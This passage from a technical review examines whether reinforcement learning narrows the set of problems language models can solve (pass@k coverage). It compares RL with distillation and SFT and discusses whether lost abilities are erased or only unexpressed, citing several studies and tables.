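All the losses above concern single answers. A model might also become unable to solve a problem that it used to solve only occasionally, and an ordinary accuracy score would barely register this. To detect it, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

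$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

In practice, they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. Averaging over a benchmark gives the share of problems the model can solve within $k$ tries, often called its coverage.

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, A and B, and RL changes the model's chances of solving them as follows:

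| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success on A | 0.05 | 0 |
| Success on B | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Average pass@1 | 0.275 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@100 | about 1.0 | 0.50 |

The model now does much better on a single try, but it can no longer solve A. Before RL, it had a 99.4% chance of solving A at least once in 100 tries.

GRPO could easily produce this pattern. If it samples eight answers per problem, a model that solves A 5% of the time gets no right answer in 66% of groups, and those groups don't reinforce the methods that work on A. Problem B produces a useful signal almost every time. If B needs a different method, reinforcing that method can make the model less likely to use the one that solves A.

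### Does RL reduce coverage?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their starting models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RLVR models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the starting models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32B starting model solved about 9% more problems within 128 tries than its RLVR version.

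They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems: pass@1 | Training problems: pass@256 | Test problems: pass@1 | Test problems: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On the test problems, the first 150 training steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so the tradeoff worsened with longer training.

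The losses show up when we compare which problems a model solves before and after RL. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a 7B starting model solved 23 at least once, and its RL version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Of 51 programming problems, the model could solve four only before RL and one only after.

With hundreds of tries, a model can sometimes reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23. Lucky guesses therefore don't seem to explain the starting model's coverage.

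Making the RL model's output as random as the starting model's didn't restore the lost coverage. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't help either. Pass@1 stayed about the same, and pass@128 was much lower. This is surprising because in theory the penalty should help preserve the less common right answers, although a coefficient this small is unlikely to do much.

Most of these losses aren't forgetting as defined earlier, because the lost problems belong to the task the model was trained on. But coverage can also drop on other tasks, as it did on IFEval when Wei and colleagues trained a model on mathematics.

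### The contrast with distillation

Yue and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's reasoning had the opposite effect on coverage. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two models built from it, an RL model and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The distilled model solved more problems than the starting model at every number of tries. They conclude that distillation can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RLVR mostly makes it better at using the ones it already has.

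This is evidence that SFT can be better than RL for coverage, but it isn't a controlled comparison of the two methods. DeepSeek's SFT examples came from a much stronger model and contain a lot of information that the RL model never received. SFT on the starting model's own answers might not increase coverage at all. The result also covers only mathematics, so it doesn't show that the distilled model kept more of its other abilities.

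The claim that RL only uses existing ways of reasoning is less well supported than the coverage results. Part of the evidence is that the starting model assigns fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, but Yue and colleagues checked this for only two AIME problems.

### Replies and later results

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* argues that RL can teach a model something new even when its coverage falls overall. The study trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over the MATH problems and tested it on 976 others. Before training, the model solved 711 of the test problems at least once in 256 tries. By the end, it no longer solved 152 of those, but it did solve 38 of the 265 it had missed before.

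Some of these changes are due to chance. If training doesn't change a problem's success rate and the model solves it only once in 256 tries before training and 256 after, that success is equally likely to come before or after. With five successes, the chance that all of them come before training is only about 3%. Of the 152 lost problems, 32 had at least five right answers before training, while only three of the 38 gained problems had at least five afterwards. So there is some evidence of new abilities, but the evidence of losses is much stronger.

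The losses also came mostly from training that helped little. On the two larger test sets, training from the fifth pass to the twentieth raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The study calls this overtraining. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, its pass@256 on that problem is already almost 100%, so more training on it can barely increase pass@256 but can still narrow the model's choice of methods.

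Its remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), skips problems the model already solves often and gives the most weight to those it hasn't solved. The table compares BBG with a version of REINFORCE that gives right answers less weight than wrong ones. Each cell shows pass@1, then pass@256.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
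| REINFORCE, 20 passes | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| REINFORCE, 5 passes | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| BBG | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Stopping early recovered much of the lost coverage and kept most of the gain. BBG kept coverage at or above its original level on all four tests, although its 10-point gain on AIME represents only three problems. RL therefore doesn't have to reduce coverage, even with the same starting model and problems.

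Later results also vary by task. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* reports that RL usually lowered the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in 1,024 tries (pass@1024). But on BoxNet, a planning task that the 14B Qwen model rarely solved, RL on mathematics raised pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change on one programming benchmark.

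The study attributes both gains and losses in coverage to changes in strategy. On average, the RL model used 2.66 different strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the starting model. Coverage falls if a strategy that becomes rarer was the only one that worked on some problems, and rises if a rare but useful strategy becomes more common. About 13% of the RL model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Those strategies may not be new, since more samples from the starting model might have included them.

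According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), RL helps when the model's most common answer is right and does harm when the right answer is present but less common. The paper recommends reporting which problems the starting model solved but the trained model no longer solves, as well as the final score.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) found no loss of coverage in a 1B OLMo 2 model trained on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and coverage within 256 tries rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The gain in pass@1 is small, so this run may not have gone far enough to reduce coverage.

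### Erased or no longer expressed?

When a model stops giving a right answer, it may have lost the underlying knowledge or skill, or it may still have it but no longer use it. Benchmarks usually can't distinguish the two. Harmon and colleagues found that some reasoning models answered multiple-choice questions with a number when the test required a letter, or put the answer inside Python code. They used a language model as a judge to allow for this, but acknowledge that their measure may still count knowledge as forgotten when a model has it but doesn't express it.

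Results from Joshi and colleagues suggest that much of the loss is of this kind. Most of the drop after fine-tuning came from tests that require free-form answers, such as programming, mathematics and instruction following. Scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and HellaSwag stayed comparatively stable, even at learning rates that caused catastrophic losses on other tests. A model that had lost most of its knowledge should have done badly on both kinds of test.

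However, the two groups of tests also measure different abilities, and writing a program may be easier to disrupt than recognizing a fact. Guessing hides part of the loss on multiple-choice tests. With four options, a model that forgets the answers to 20% of the questions loses only 15 points, because it guesses a quarter of them correctly. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same ability in both forms, so that differences between abilities don't affect the comparison.

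They found this pattern for both SFT and self-distillation, so training on the model's own answers doesn't prevent it. The comparison didn't include their GRPO runs. The RLHF results of Bai and colleagues may reflect a similar pattern, since their large models improved on every benchmark except one that required free-form answers.

A more direct test is to try to restore the ability. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier studies that did this. Kotha and colleagues (2024) recovered lost abilities by changing the prompt, and Zheng and colleagues (2025) did so by briefly retraining on a few old examples.

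Palit and colleagues found that a model can recover some forgotten facts without seeing them again. They taught a small language model two sets of facts about invented people, then trained it on new facts whose answers resembled those in only one set. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new facts continued, and then slowly declined. The facts that returned must have still been stored in the model when recall collapsed.

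Early training moves the model's internal representations of all the facts in the same direction, toward the kind of answer the new facts have. This hides the old facts but barely changes their positions relative to one another. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shared movement interferes, and training reverses it. Smaller changes to the representations of individual facts keep accumulating and cause the later, lasting decline. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts.

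This is a form of supervised training, so SFT can hide knowledge without erasing it. Comparing RL and SFT during such a collapse would exaggerate SFT's lasting damage. But when the new facts resembled both old sets, recall of both declined steadily and did not recover, so SFT can also erase knowledge.

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether solutions to Countdown problems that a model lost during RL were still within its ability. The study grouped solutions by their opening, such as "4 ×". As PPO trained a 3B Qwen model from step 50 to step 275, its success rate on a single try rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the share of all valid solutions it found in 320 tries fell from 33.7% to 11.1%. The starting model, which rarely used the required format, had found only 9.7%, so most of the solutions lost during RL were ones that RL had earlier made accessible.

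When Zhou and Li supplied an opening that the late model rarely chose, the model reached a valid solution with that opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without help. Some increase was inevitable, since the model no longer had to choose the opening. But the step-50 model succeeded only 11.3% of the time with the same help, so the late model had become better at completing these solutions even as it became less likely to start them.

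Asking the model to try other methods didn't bring the solutions back. Zhou and Li then replaced some of the late model's weights with a blend of late and step-50 weights. This increased the share of solutions found by 37%, with no loss of accuracy on a single try, which suggests that RL hadn't erased the missing solutions. Blending didn't reliably reduce forgetting for Harmon and colleagues, perhaps because their models were further apart.

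Zhou and Li also report that an SFT model kept more than twice as much coverage as an RL model. Coverage in their RL runs fell as accuracy rose, so this would be an exception of type (a) only if the SFT model was about as accurate as the RL model and the loss of coverage extended beyond the training task.

Restoring an ability shows that training didn't erase it, if the recovery method doesn't teach it again. *HyperRepair* (2026) recovers general abilities by adding a new pathway beside the frozen fine-tuned weights, so the recovered abilities could come partly from that pathway. Retraining on old examples could also reteach the ability, so it needs a control, such as giving the same training to a model that never had the ability.

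The evidence so far shows that both SFT and RL can leave abilities intact but unused. For SFT, the evidence comes mainly from facts and from the gap between free-form and multiple-choice tests. For RL, it comes mainly from arithmetic solutions and from refusals and mathematics that a different prompt or opening partly restored. To find out which method erases more, researchers could train the same model with each method until both versions improve equally, apply the same recovery test to each, and measure the drop again. If SFT's drop then fell to the level of RL's, RL's retention advantage would be mostly a difference in what the models express.
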